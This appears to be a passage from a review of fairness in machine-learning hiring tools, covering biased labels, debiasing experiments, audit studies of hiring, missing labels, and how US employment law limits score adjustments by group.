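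This result is odd because the blind scores are the right answers, and a method that only removes the effect of a penalty shouldn't beat a model trained without the penalty. Peña and colleagues suggest that removing gender information made the model concentrate on the other features. That could explain why adversarial training did better than ordinary training on biased scores, but not why it did better than training on blind scores, where using gender wouldn't have helped the model.

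More likely, the model trained on blind scores hadn't learned as much as it could. It received all seven competencies directly and had to infer only the sector from the text, yet it missed more than a fifth of the best applicants. The adversarial part may have improved training in some way unrelated to bias. The researchers could test this by applying adversarial training to the blind scores too. If recall also rose to 83 percent or more, the gain would have nothing to do with correcting bias. Until someone runs that test, the blind-score model is a poor upper limit for judging the other methods, and the 7.6-point gap in recall between adversarial training and removing words is weak evidence about which one handles bias better.

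The two methods look best by different standards. An employer who wanted demographic parity would remove the gendered words, because adversarial training left a larger gap between men and women. But adversarial training also found more of the best applicants of both sexes, so an employer who wanted accuracy would prefer it, and the women it found might too.

### Nine ways of turning text into numbers

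Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested whether the results depend on the language model, using nine embedding models that ranged from simple word averages to OpenAI's commercial embeddings. A classifier identified gender from the original biographies with 96.9 to 99.5 percent accuracy. After scrubbing, which removed names, pronouns and titles, accuracy was still 74.5 to 80.2 percent. OpenAI's larger model had the highest figure in both cases, so better embeddings may also capture more of the subtle clues to gender.

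They then trained scoring models on the biased scores and shortlisted 100 people. The table gives the range across the nine embeddings. The recall gap is the difference between the share of the best men and the share of the best women that a model shortlisted.

| Training on biased scores | Average recall | Recall gap (percentage points) | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 62.5–71.4% | 48.6–62.7 | 0.24–0.33 |
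| Original, adversarial training | 70.3–79.2% | 19.0–48.6 | 0.35–0.70 |
| Scrubbed biographies | 71.2–78.2% | 8.9–20.9 | 0.67–0.92 |
| Scrubbed, adversarial training | 75.2–81.1% | 11.1–25.2 | 0.64–0.89 |

Scrubbing reduced the recall gap more than adversarial training did for almost every embedding. On scrubbed text, adversarial training usually raised recall but widened the gap about as often as it narrowed it. Small differences between embeddings mean little because the recall figures are consistent with a true top 100 of 49 men and 51 women, so finding one more woman raises women's recall by about two points.

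Even with scrubbed text, only two of the nine embeddings reached a selection ratio of 0.8, with or without adversarial training. Peña and colleagues' 2025 models did much better after the team removed gendered words. The team removed more words, but it also used a longer shortlist, and the same score penalty lowers the ratio more when the shortlist is shorter. Suppose 4,800 people apply, half of them women, and men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve, with women's average half a standard deviation lower. If the employer shortlists 1,000 applicants, the selection ratio is about 0.50. If it shortlists only 100, the ratio is about 0.29. So ratios from shortlists of different lengths aren't comparable.

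The study also shows why an employer can't judge these models by their error against the biased scores. With the original biographies, the GloVe embedding had the smallest average error, 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also had the largest recall gap, finding 98 percent of the best men and 35 percent of the best women. With scrubbed biographies and no adversarial training, OpenAI's larger embedding had the largest error, 0.087, and the highest average recall, 78.2 percent.

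As in Wick and colleagues' tests, a model that matches the biased labels more closely can be further from the truth. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys therefore treat error against these labels as a measure of how closely a model matches them, not of how good it is. When choosing between versions of a model, they accepted up to 30 percent more error on the original biographies, and up to 10 percent more on the scrubbed ones, to get more similar scores for men and women.

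### Why the standards agree in FairCVdb

That way of choosing a model works in FairCVdb because men and women are equally good candidates there. A perfect model would shortlist them at equal rates, find all of the best people in each group, and give an application the same score whoever sent it. It would satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal treatment while also being accurate, and the added penalty makes a model worse on all four. The experiments are strong evidence that models reproduce biased labels when they can detect gender, and that removing the clues to gender helps. They don't show which standard an employer should choose when the standards conflict, because the standards almost never conflict in FairCVdb.

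FairCVdb also makes the penalty unusually easy to remove. The penalty depends on gender rather than on anything a woman has done, such as taking a career break. Every applicant also has a score, so the data have no selective labels. *FairCVtest Demo* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) describes an online version in which users can change the amount of bias in the training scores while the underlying blind scores stay the same.

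### Other generators

Other tools let researchers change more of these conditions. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes one that adds a chosen bias to the training data, applies a fairness method, and tests the resulting model on data without the added bias. Akpinar and colleagues used it to check Blum and Stangl's theorem that a fairness constraint can recover the best rule when records of suitable people from a minority group are missing.

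The sandbox shows how much the theorem's assumption of unlimited data matters. The minority made up 20 percent of the data, and the constraint was equalized odds, which missing records don't distort if they are missing at random. With 300 training records, the constrained model agreed with the best rule on 84 percent of test cases. Agreement rose to 94 percent with 3,000 records and 98 percent with 30,000. With 3,000 records, an unconstrained model came closer to the best rule than the constrained one when no more than a fifth of the suitable minority members were missing. An employer with mildly biased records, and only a few thousand of them, could therefore do worse by adding the constraint. The test was hard, though, because even the best rule misjudged 40 percent of people. An employer with more informative applications might need fewer records.

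Akpinar and colleagues then changed the base rates. When the best rule selected half of the minority and 80 percent of the majority, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42 percent of minority cases, below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. The constraint also failed to recover the best rule when the two groups had different rates of label error.

Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, go further by separating real differences between groups from errors in measuring them. Their generator has separate settings for each, both for the features and for the label. Simplified and applied to hiring, the part that produces the label is

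merit = ability − g × A + noise

recorded merit = merit − d × A + noise,

where A is 1 for women and 0 for men. Here g is a real gap, which Baumann and colleagues call historical bias because they assume that it has social causes, and d is the raters' penalty.

One experiment used an imaginary college that admits students by test score. When the scores reflected a real gap in skills, removing the column that recorded each applicant's group had no effect, and imposing demographic parity made the decisions less accurate as the gap grew. When the gap came from a flawed test, removing the column could create unfairness, because a model with access to it could adjust for the flaw. Separate cut-offs for each group could correct several kinds of bias, but not bias in the recorded label.

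*ProbLog4Fairness* reuses this generator and notes that g and d affect the recorded label in mathematically equivalent ways. This is the two-worlds problem again, except that the researcher decides which labels count as true. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) applies much the same equations to loans.

None of these generators produces a believable CV. For *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) collected 1,211 real CVs from volunteers in Europe and recombined the contents of 948 of them into 1,730 synthetic ones. Crowd workers who tried to tell the real CVs from the synthetic ones were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

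However, these CVs come without any suitability score, so a researcher can measure which candidates a tool ranks higher but not whether those candidates are more suitable. To protect the donors, Saldivar and colleagues required at least 20 real CVs for any combination of traits. As a result, each synthetic CV represents only one protected trait, and only 270 represent gender. Researchers can't use them to study how a tool treats older women, for example.

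### A benchmark that could separate the standards

A better benchmark would use realistic applications and let researchers separately vary the raters' penalty, the true difference between groups, how strongly an application reveals gender, and whose labels the employer has. The following example shows how changing the penalty and the true difference can reverse the results.

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for 400 places. Merit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and applications reveal it exactly unless stated otherwise. Consider four worlds:

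- **Unfair penalty**: men and women are equally good, but raters take half a point off every woman.
- **Visible gap**: raters are fair, but women's merit is half a point lower on average, and their applications show it.
- **Hidden gap**: raters are fair and applications look equally good, but every woman is half a point worse than her application suggests.
- **Career-break penalty**: men and women are equally good. Half of the women have taken a career break, which doesn't affect their merit, but raters take a full point off for it.

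The first model is trained to reproduce the records, and uses gender where that improves its predictions. The second ranks people in the same way but shortlists 200 men and 200 women. The third is not given gender but is given everything else, including career breaks. The table shows how many of the 400 best applicants each model shortlists.

| World | Copies the records | Adds demographic parity | Can't detect gender |
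|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair penalty | 332 | 400 | 400 |
| Visible gap | 400 | 332 | 400 |
| Hidden gap | 400 | 332 | 332 |
| Career-break penalty | 324 | 337 | 324 |

FairCVdb is a version of the unfair-penalty world, where parity and blindness to gender both work perfectly. If the gap is real, parity does harm. Blindness handles a real gap that is visible, but when the gap is hidden, the most accurate model would have to mark women down for being women. A defender of equal treatment would accept the loss of 68 places in that hidden-gap world. Neither parity nor blindness does much about the career-break penalty, but a model that scored only job-relevant criteria would ignore breaks and find all 400.

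The benchmark should score every model against both the unbiased and the recorded labels. In both the unfair-penalty and hidden-gap worlds, an employer checking the models against its own records would find that a model that copies those records gets 400 right and either remedy gets 332. A researcher with the unbiased labels can see that the remedies are right in one of these worlds and wrong in the other.

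The strength of the gender clues would determine how closely the third model resembles the first. Researchers could vary the clues, from applications that reveal nothing about gender to ones like the original FairCVdb biographies, which reveal it almost perfectly. To study selective labels, they could simulate a manager who rejects some applicants, perhaps holding women to a higher standard, and reserve the rejected applicants' scores for testing. They could then count the good applicants the manager missed.

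To avoid the problems in the existing studies, researchers should also train every method several times on each set of labels, biased and unbiased, so that gains from a better training procedure aren't mistaken for bias correction. They should vary the number of records from a few hundred upwards, since a method that needs 30,000 is little use to most employers.

Someone would still have to choose the size of the penalty and whom it affects, and a benchmark is informative about real hiring only if those choices resemble what real raters do.

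## What audit experiments and hiring records show

Audit experiments provide evidence about what real raters do. The applicants are invented, as in FairCVdb, but the employers are real and don't know they are in an experiment. In hiring records, both the applicants and the employers are real. Neither source gives an unbiased label for each applicant, so researchers have to infer what they can from how the data were produced.

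### Equal callbacks by design

In *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, an audit study of age, Neumark, Burn and Button (2015) sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings in retail sales, administration, security and janitorial work in 11 US cities. The applicants were aged 29–31, 49–51 or 64–66. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Fairness* that the callback rate was 18 percent lower for middle-aged applicants than for young applicants, and 35 percent lower for the oldest.

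In ordinary hiring records, a gap between groups could reflect discrimination, real differences between the groups or both. An audit study is designed to rule out real differences by assigning skills and other details at random, so that the groups are equally qualified on average. Without discrimination, their callback rates should differ only by chance. The "we're all equal" assumption is therefore true by design in an audit, whereas an employer with ordinary records has to assume it.

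Age is harder to isolate than a name, because older people usually have longer work histories. A 65-year-old with only ten years of experience looks unusual, but listing forty years makes the résumé differ from a 30-year-old's in more than age. Neumark and colleagues gave older applicants several kinds of work history, including some with a recent move to a less demanding "bridge job". After correcting for possible biases in the comparison, they still found strong evidence of discrimination against older women, especially near retirement age, but considerably less against older men. The raw gaps therefore don't necessarily show the exact penalty that every older applicant faces.

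The experiment estimates an average penalty across many employers. With about three applications per opening, it can't show how biased any one employer was or which older applicants would have got a callback if they had been younger. It also can't show who would have done the job well, because the applicants are fictitious.

### Using the audit to repair labels

Sariola and colleagues used the experiment to study what happens when a model learns from discriminatory callbacks. They combined the middle-aged and oldest applicants into one "older" group. Employers had called back 2,505 of 13,401 younger applicants (19 percent) and 3,587 of 25,532 older ones (14 percent). The features included sex, city, typing speed, volunteering and whether the applicant spoke Spanish.

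The researchers then tried to repair the labels. For an application with features x, they estimated

age effect(x) = predicted chance of a callback if younger − predicted chance if older.

The repair works as follows:

1. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from the features and age group.
2. Make a "virtual twin" of each application by switching its age group, and calculate the age effect from the two predictions.
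3. Find the younger applicant with a callback whose age effect is largest, and change the label to "no callback".
4. Find the older applicant without a callback whose rejection was most likely due to age, and change the label to "callback".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until both groups have the same callback rate.

In the full dataset, this would change about 408 labels in each group, or 2 percent of all labels, and bring both callback rates to 15.6 percent.

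Sariola and colleagues compared the repair with a common remedy, which is to delete older applicants without callbacks at random until the two rates match. Like re-weighting, this changes the balance of the training records without correcting any individual label. Each model shortlisted the 16 percent of test applications with the highest scores. The researchers then measured the false positive gap, which is the share of younger applicants labelled "no callback" whom the model shortlisted, minus the same share for older applicants. A positive gap means that the model favours younger people. These are the results for random forests:

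| Training data | Labels used for testing | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded callbacks | Recorded | +0.038 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Recorded | −0.031 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Repaired | +0.042 |
| Repaired callbacks | Repaired | +0.017 |

An employer that equalised callback rates and tested the model on its own records would conclude that the model now slightly favoured older applicants, but on repaired labels the same kind of model favours younger ones. Also repairing the training labels cut the gap from 0.042 to 0.017 and lowered the AUC by about one percentage point. With a neural network, the gap on repaired labels after equalising callback rates was 0.095.

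Recorded labels are likely to mislead in this direction because, as in Blum and Stangl's example, wrongly rejected people count as false positives when a model shortlists them. Even a model that ignored age could therefore seem to favour older people.

The researchers also removed older applicants with callbacks until the difference in callback rates roughly doubled, to ten percentage points. The gap after equalising was then −0.038 on recorded labels and +0.133 on repaired ones. Training on repaired labels reduced the gap on repaired labels to 0.049 and lowered AUC by about two points.

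### How far to trust the repair

The audit supports the repair's premise that callback rates should be equal, but not the selection of which labels to change, which depends on the random forest's estimates. The forest's features include a code for the type of work history, such as young, middle-aged, old or bridging. Switching an applicant's age without changing this code may create combinations that the experiment rarely or never sent to employers, such as a 30-year-old with an old person's work history.

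The published algorithm also does not match its explanation. Step 4 should select the older applicants with the largest age effects, since they had the most to gain from being younger, but the printed version selects those with the smallest. This may be only a printing error, but if the experiments followed the printed version, the repair gave callbacks to the wrong older applicants.

The audit also doesn't show what the right callback rate is. The repair moves callbacks from younger applicants to older ones and keeps the total fixed. But if employers without age bias would have called everyone back at the rate they called younger applicants, about 1,190 older applicants should gain a callback without any younger applicant losing one.

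The reported change in the gap is also larger than the method seems to allow. Changing 408 labels in each group could raise the false positive gap by at most about 0.055, even if the model had shortlisted all of those applicants. The reported rise, from −0.031 to +0.042, is 0.073. The experiment must have differed from its description. The gap could still have changed sign, but the exact figures are doubtful.

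Another weakness of the best result, 0.017, is that the same method produced both the training and the test labels. A model trained on repaired labels will tend to agree with other labels repaired the same way, whether or not the repairs are right. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true measure of applicants' quality.

The models were also poor at predicting callbacks. The random forest trained on recorded labels had an AUC of about 58 percent, where guessing would give 50. Its accuracy was 77.6 percent, lower than the 84 percent it would have reached by predicting that nobody would get a callback. The résumés were similar by design, so the models had little to learn from. A model with more detailed information might reproduce the bias more strongly or more weakly.

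A simpler test, which doesn't need the repaired labels, would compare the shares of younger and older applicants that each model shortlists. The two groups are equally qualified by design, so a clear difference would show that the model was responding to age or to signs of it.

This reasoning fails when the groups differ. In another test, Sariola and colleagues resampled the data so that 90 percent of younger applicants but 10 percent of older ones spoke Spanish, which employers valued. The neural network's gap after equalising was −0.11 on recorded labels and +0.27 on repaired ones. But if Spanish is useful in the job, a fair employer would call back a larger share of the younger group. The repair forces the callback rates to be equal and so treats a real difference in skills as discrimination, which means part of the 0.27 may be an error in the repaired labels.

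### Real applicants with missing labels

Hiring records can show outcomes for real applicants, but only for those the employer let through. The company that Li and colleagues studied received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. It rejected 95 percent of them without an interview and hired about a tenth of the rest.

Li and colleagues trained their models on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose among later applicants. The standard model used only the first term of the formula below, and the exploring model used both:

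score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty,

where uncertainty is higher for applicants with features that are unusual in the training data. As described earlier, both models' picks had higher estimated hiring rates than the recruiters' (32 percent for the standard model and 27 percent for the exploring one, against 10 percent), but only the exploring model chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

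The hiring figures for the models are estimates, because recruiters never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues checked these estimates in three ways, each with different assumptions.

The first check used only people who had interviews, so the researchers didn't have to guess any outcomes. They built a model of recruiters' preferences and compared the half of the interviewees it scored highest with the half the standard model scored highest. The company had hired 16.7 percent of the people whom only the standard model put in the top half and 7.5 percent of those whom only the recruiter model put there. However, this check leaves out any success recruiters had in screening out weak applicants before the interviews.

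The second check, which produced the estimates of 32 and 27 percent, gives more weight to interviewees of a kind that recruiters rarely chose. Suppose a model picks 100 economists and 100 theatre graduates. Recruiters interviewed 20 of the economists and five of the theatre graduates, and the company hired two people from each group. The hiring rate was 16 percent across all 25 interviewees, but 10 percent for the economists and 40 percent for the theatre graduates. Because the model picked equal numbers from each group, the estimate for its picks is the average of those two rates, 25 percent. This estimate is right only if the five theatre graduates interviewed were typical of the 100, and five people are a small sample.

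The third check used the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were much more lenient than others. This let the researchers study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener. The company hired 8.5 percent of the borderline applicants with above-median scores from the standard model and 5.6 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The racial difference was clearer: 4.5 percent of the high scorers were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9 percent of the low scorers. This method doesn't assume that recruiters acted only on recorded information, but it doesn't cover applicants whom every screener would have rejected.

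All three checks rely on the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Among them, the ones recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating, but the sample is too small and selective to show that the hiring decisions were fair.

The study also tested two of the standards discussed earlier. Removing race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model reduced the Black and Hispanic share of its picks from 24 to 14 percent, while the Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent. The model had rated Asian applicants as familiar because they were common in the data. Without ethnicity as an input, it rated their education and work histories as more unusual and gave them a larger bonus. The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly.

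The other test required the standard model's picks to match the racial mix of applicants, which is close to demographic parity. The estimated hiring rate fell from 32 to about 10 percent. Li and colleagues blame the rigid quota, which made the model pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every 100 applications, however strong or weak that batch was. But the company interviewed nearly six people per 100 applications, so one pick per 100 can't by itself explain so large a fall. The exploring model chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the standard model did under the quota, with a much higher estimated hiring rate, so the result is weak evidence against parity in general.

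### Measuring fairness when labels are missing

Missing labels also make it hard to test whether a score is fair. Suppose 50 men and 50 women are suitable, and an employer hires 40 of the men and 20 of the women. It has hired 80 percent of suitable men but only 40 percent of suitable women. If it looks only at the people it hired, however, it will count 40 out of 40 suitable men and 20 out of 20 suitable women as hired. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that an equal opportunity test limited to accepted people always shows a gap of zero. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem because it needs no labels.

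An employer could use a model to predict the missing labels. If it then compares the share of suitable people in two groups,

estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is the share of a group that the employer rejected and ε is the average amount by which the model overestimates the suitability of those rejected people. Suppose an employer rejects 95 percent of applicants, as Li and colleagues' company did. If the model underestimates rejected women by four percentage points and is right about rejected men, the estimated share of suitable women will be 3.8 points too low. With so many rejections, the fairness test depends almost entirely on the model's guesses.

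The employer can estimate ε by re-weighting the people it previously accepted, much as Li and colleagues did. This works only if every kind of applicant it now rejects had some chance of acceptance in the past. An employer that has never hired a theatre graduate can't learn from its records how theatre graduates perform.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proposes a method that accepts some people whose outcomes are uncertain. In a lending simulation, it reduced the equal opportunity gap to 0.03, while three fairness methods that checked only accepted borrowers left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. The lender ended up with less money, about 1,250 units compared with 1,630. The experiments didn't cover hiring, and the method assumes that the observed labels are correct. If managers rate new employees unfairly, hiring a wider range of people will only add more ratings with the same bias.

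### Two labels for the same people

The school performance data that *ABCFair* used avoid both missing labels and artificial bias. To create the dataset, Lenders and Calders (2023, *Real-life Performance of Fairness Interventions*) took records of whether high-school students had passed an exam and asked people to estimate the students' performance from written descriptions. Each student therefore has both an actual result and a human judgement, which may reflect stereotypes.

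Researchers can train a model on the judgements and test it on the exam results, as *ABCFair* did, without having to assume how the bias works. This test relies on the exam itself being fair. The judgements also came from participants in an experiment rather than managers filling a job, so the errors in them may differ from those in hiring records. An employer could build a similar dataset by having managers predict how applicants would do on a work test that all applicants take.

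### Recruiters with and without an algorithm

A biased score may do little harm if the people using it correct its mistakes. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. An algorithm recommended 100 candidates for each job, and recruiters could look at the list or skip it. The study covered 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025.

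The table shows women's chance of selection divided by men's, among everyone whose CV was available. The first row shows what would have happened if recruiters had simply contacted the algorithm's top candidates.

| How candidates were chosen | Selection ratio |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.854 |
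| – candidates they took from the recommendations | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found in later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters clearly contacted a more balanced group than the algorithm would have. This result is more encouraging than that of the hospital study, in which doctors corrected little of the score's bias. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produced the fairest lists.

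That conclusion is less secure, because recruiters chose which jobs to use the recommendations for. On the jobs where they looked at them, the algorithm's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710. The overall ratio was 0.699, so the ratio on the other jobs must have been roughly 0.68. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters selected any candidates, which could account for most of the 0.04 difference between recruiters who looked and those who didn't.

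The ratios also don't measure how much of the imbalance was unfair, because they compare the people contacted with everyone in the database, not with everyone qualified for the job. Comparing people within the same occupation helps a little. Women were still under-represented in 74 of 87 job categories, with ratios of 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 for nurses and midwives, but over-represented in executive management, at 1.39. Men and women in the same category may still differ in experience or in the jobs they want. Jobindex had hidden names, photographs and gender from recruiters since 2021, so any bias would have had to depend on other clues. Kaya and Bogers also had to infer many people's gender from their first names, although the results were similar when they used only self-reported gender.

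The algorithm's training label was also selective, because Jobindex trained it only on replies from candidates whom recruiters had contacted, not on people they had passed over. A positive reply also shows interest in a job rather than ability to do it, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers eventually hired. Jobindex could randomize which jobs come with a list of recommendations to test whether the recommendations themselves make recruiters' choices more balanced. To test whether the more balanced choices are also better, it would need employers to report whom they hired and how those people performed.

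## What employment law allows

An employer's correction for biased labels must itself be lawful. In the United States, the main federal statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It doesn't mention parity, calibration or label bias, but it limits how an employer can pursue parity or calibration and how it can correct label bias. Employers are fairly free to choose what a score predicts and which features it uses, but much less free to handle applicants' scores differently by group.

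### Two kinds of discrimination

**Disparate treatment** means treating someone worse because of their group. Under the statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, an applicant can win by showing that sex or race was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors also mattered. A model that uses an applicant's sex as an input is therefore risky, even if it gives sex very little weight.

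**Disparate impact** means using a practice that looks neutral but screens out one group disproportionately, without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Justia's summary of the case describes job requirements that the employer had not designed to measure whether people could learn a particular job. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. A case has three steps:

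1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt. Very few applicants win this way.

Title VII doesn't require demographic parity. A gap in selection rates can force an employer to justify its score, but the law doesn't require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. Equal treatment fits the ban on disparate treatment well, but it isn't a complete defence. A score that ignores names and pronouns may still have an unlawful disparate impact if it undervalues public service and more women than men have done it.

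Balancing the final hires doesn't excuse an unbalanced shortlist either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of White candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the White candidates. The Supreme Court held that the state still had to show that the test measured skills relevant to the job. Friedler and colleagues' argument for judging fairness by the final hires would not have helped the state.

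### Proving that a score is job-related

Employers usually defend a score by validating it, often by showing that it predicts a criterion such as supervisors' ratings. If the ratings are biased, a model that reproduces the bias can appear valid, as it did in world one.

Courts can reject the criterion an employer uses to validate a hiring score. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a company had validated its tests against supervisors' judgments of which of two employees was better. The Supreme Court found this standard too vague because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978, employers should also check their criteria for anything that would unfairly alter one group's results. Calibration against ratings therefore helps an employer only to the extent that the employer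 can defend the ratings.

This gives employers a legal reason to correct the target, at least when they can do so for everyone. An employer might have new raters reassess all employees under one rubric, or replace ratings with a better measure of performance. Either would strengthen the job-relatedness defence without treating anyone differently because of their group.

### The ban on adjusting scores by group

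In 1991 Congress banned "race norming", the practice of converting test scores into percentiles within each racial group. The US Employment Service had been doing this with aptitude tests, so a Black applicant who beat 70 percent of Black test-takers got the same reported score as a White applicant who beat 70 percent of White test-takers. Title VII now forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

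This rules out the simplest way to reach demographic parity, which is to set a lower cut-off for the group with lower scores. Shortlisting the top 200 men and the top 200 women has the same effect. Cole's version of equal opportunity also needs separate cut-offs. The rule that Blum and Stangl's constraint recovers may be unlawful too, if the model has to use an applicant's sex to score them.

The ban also prevents an employer from calibrating scores separately for each group. In the earlier example, an auditor who trusted the biased records would add 0.05 to men's scores and subtract 0.05 from women's. This would make the scores fit the records better, but it would be an adjustment by sex. The employer can't defend it on grounds of accuracy, because business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. Even if every woman really were half a point worse than her application suggested,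 the employer couldn't take half a point off women's scores. It can still use a single score that happens to be calibrated in both groups.

Some hiring scores may not count as an "employment related test". The pymetrics games look like one, but a model that scores résumés is a less obvious case. Even if résumé scores aren't covered, an employer that used separate cut-offs for different groups would probably face a disparate treatment claim.

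### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

An employer that tries to avoid one kind of discrimination can be accused of the other. In 2003 the city of New Haven gave firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 White candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the White pass rate. No Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. A group of mostly White firefighters who had done well on the exams then sued the city.

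In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for firefighters whose city had discarded their promotion exam results. It held that an employer may not discard results because of race unless it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. A low ratio of minority to white pass rates wasn't enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related or that it had refused an equally good, less discriminatory alternative.

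The Court treated designing a test differently. Before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. Timing therefore matters for a hiring score. Rejecting a shortlist after seeing its racial make-up looks like what New Haven did, whereas improving the features or the target before anyone applies looks more like designing a test. Replacing a model already in use falls between the two, though an employer is probably safer if the new model applies only to future applicants.

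### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule also comes from the Uniform Guidelines. If an employer selects 67 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of White applicants, the selection ratio is 67/90, or 0.74. Because this is below 0.8, federal agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact.

Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies meant the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to pursue. It has never defined discrimination in law, so courts can find a disparate impact when the ratio of selection rates is above 0.8 and reject a claim when it is below. They usually consider whether the difference in rates is statistically significant, and some also consider whether it is large enough to matter.

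Raghavan and Kim illustrate the problem with two firms that each select 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have pointed to discrimination against men. Even the larger firm's result is fairly weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in ten.

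The ratio of selection rates also depends on how selective the employer is. Hiring 2 percent of White applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants gives a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. Passing 90 percent and 73 percent gives 0.81, which meets it, although the gap excludes 17 percent of Black applicants in the second process and only 0.5 percent in the first.

Raghavan and Kim are also concerned about developers treating the ratio of the groups' selection rates as a target. A developer can improve the ratio without making the model fairer to real applicants, either by choosing a cut-off at which the groups' rates happen to be close or by adding well-qualified members of one group to the test data.

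Raghavan and Kim want audits to keep comparing selection rates, because biased labels can't distort that comparison. They would also test the score's accuracy, whether accuracy differs between groups, and calibration. Those tests need labels, so biased ratings can distort them. As a partial check, they suggest fitting a separate model to each group's records. If the two models differ greatly, raters may have judged similar people differently, though a real difference between the groups could produce the same pattern.

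### Choosing among models at pymetrics

The vendor pymetrics used the selection ratio to choose among models. In 2020 it paid Northeastern University for an audit, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the university's team kept control of the methods and findings.

Pymetrics trained each model to tell a client's chosen employees from other people in its database. The models didn't receive anyone's sex or race. To test them, the company used a separate "bias group", usually of more than 10,000 people who had volunteered that information. The software searched for a set of features that predicted well and produced similar pass rates across the sexes and races in the bias group. A model could go into use only if the lowest pass rate was at least 0.8 of the highest, with cutoffs at both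 the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores.

The auditors found that the code did this correctly. They fed it manipulated employee data and couldn't get a biased model past the test. The code didn't stop a data scientist from skipping the test, but a second data scientist had to review every model and a checklist of more than 100 questions.

Under Title VII, choosing a model with a smaller gap in selection rates is a much safer way to pursue parity than setting separate cut-offs, because every applicant faces the same model and threshold. It also resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative that the statute encourages. Raghavan and Kim note that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in their selection rates, so an employer may be able to narrow a gap with little loss of accuracy.

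But the audit provides little evidence about label bias. By agreement, the auditors didn't question the choice of the four-fifths rule, and they didn't examine whether the games predicted job performance. If a client's managers had overlooked mothers when naming their best employees, a model could learn the same bias and still select enough women to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

The method also has legal limits. The company was interested in testing combinations of race and gender, such as Black women, but regulators didn't recognise those categories. Wilson and colleagues explain that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could lead to a lawsuit.

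### Does correcting labels count as adjusting scores?

Correcting labels by group uses sex or race earlier in the process than adjusting scores does, but the result can be the same. In the earlier example, a model scores a woman of merit 0.7 at 0.6 because raters took 0.1 off every woman's mark. Adding 0.1 to her score because she is a woman would break the 1991 ban. If the employer instead adds 0.1 to women's past ratings and retrains the model, she also scores 0.7. It is unsettled whether the second approach is lawful.

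Because of this equivalence, changing the ratings could count as an adjustment. The law forbids anyone to "otherwise alter the results" of a test by group, and that ban would achieve little if employers could avoid it by making the same change a step earlier. A man who loses his place to the woman could also argue that sex was a motivating factor, because the employer changed the ratings based on sex. Raghavan and Kim report that developers worry enough about such claims to avoid many techniques that use group membership directly.

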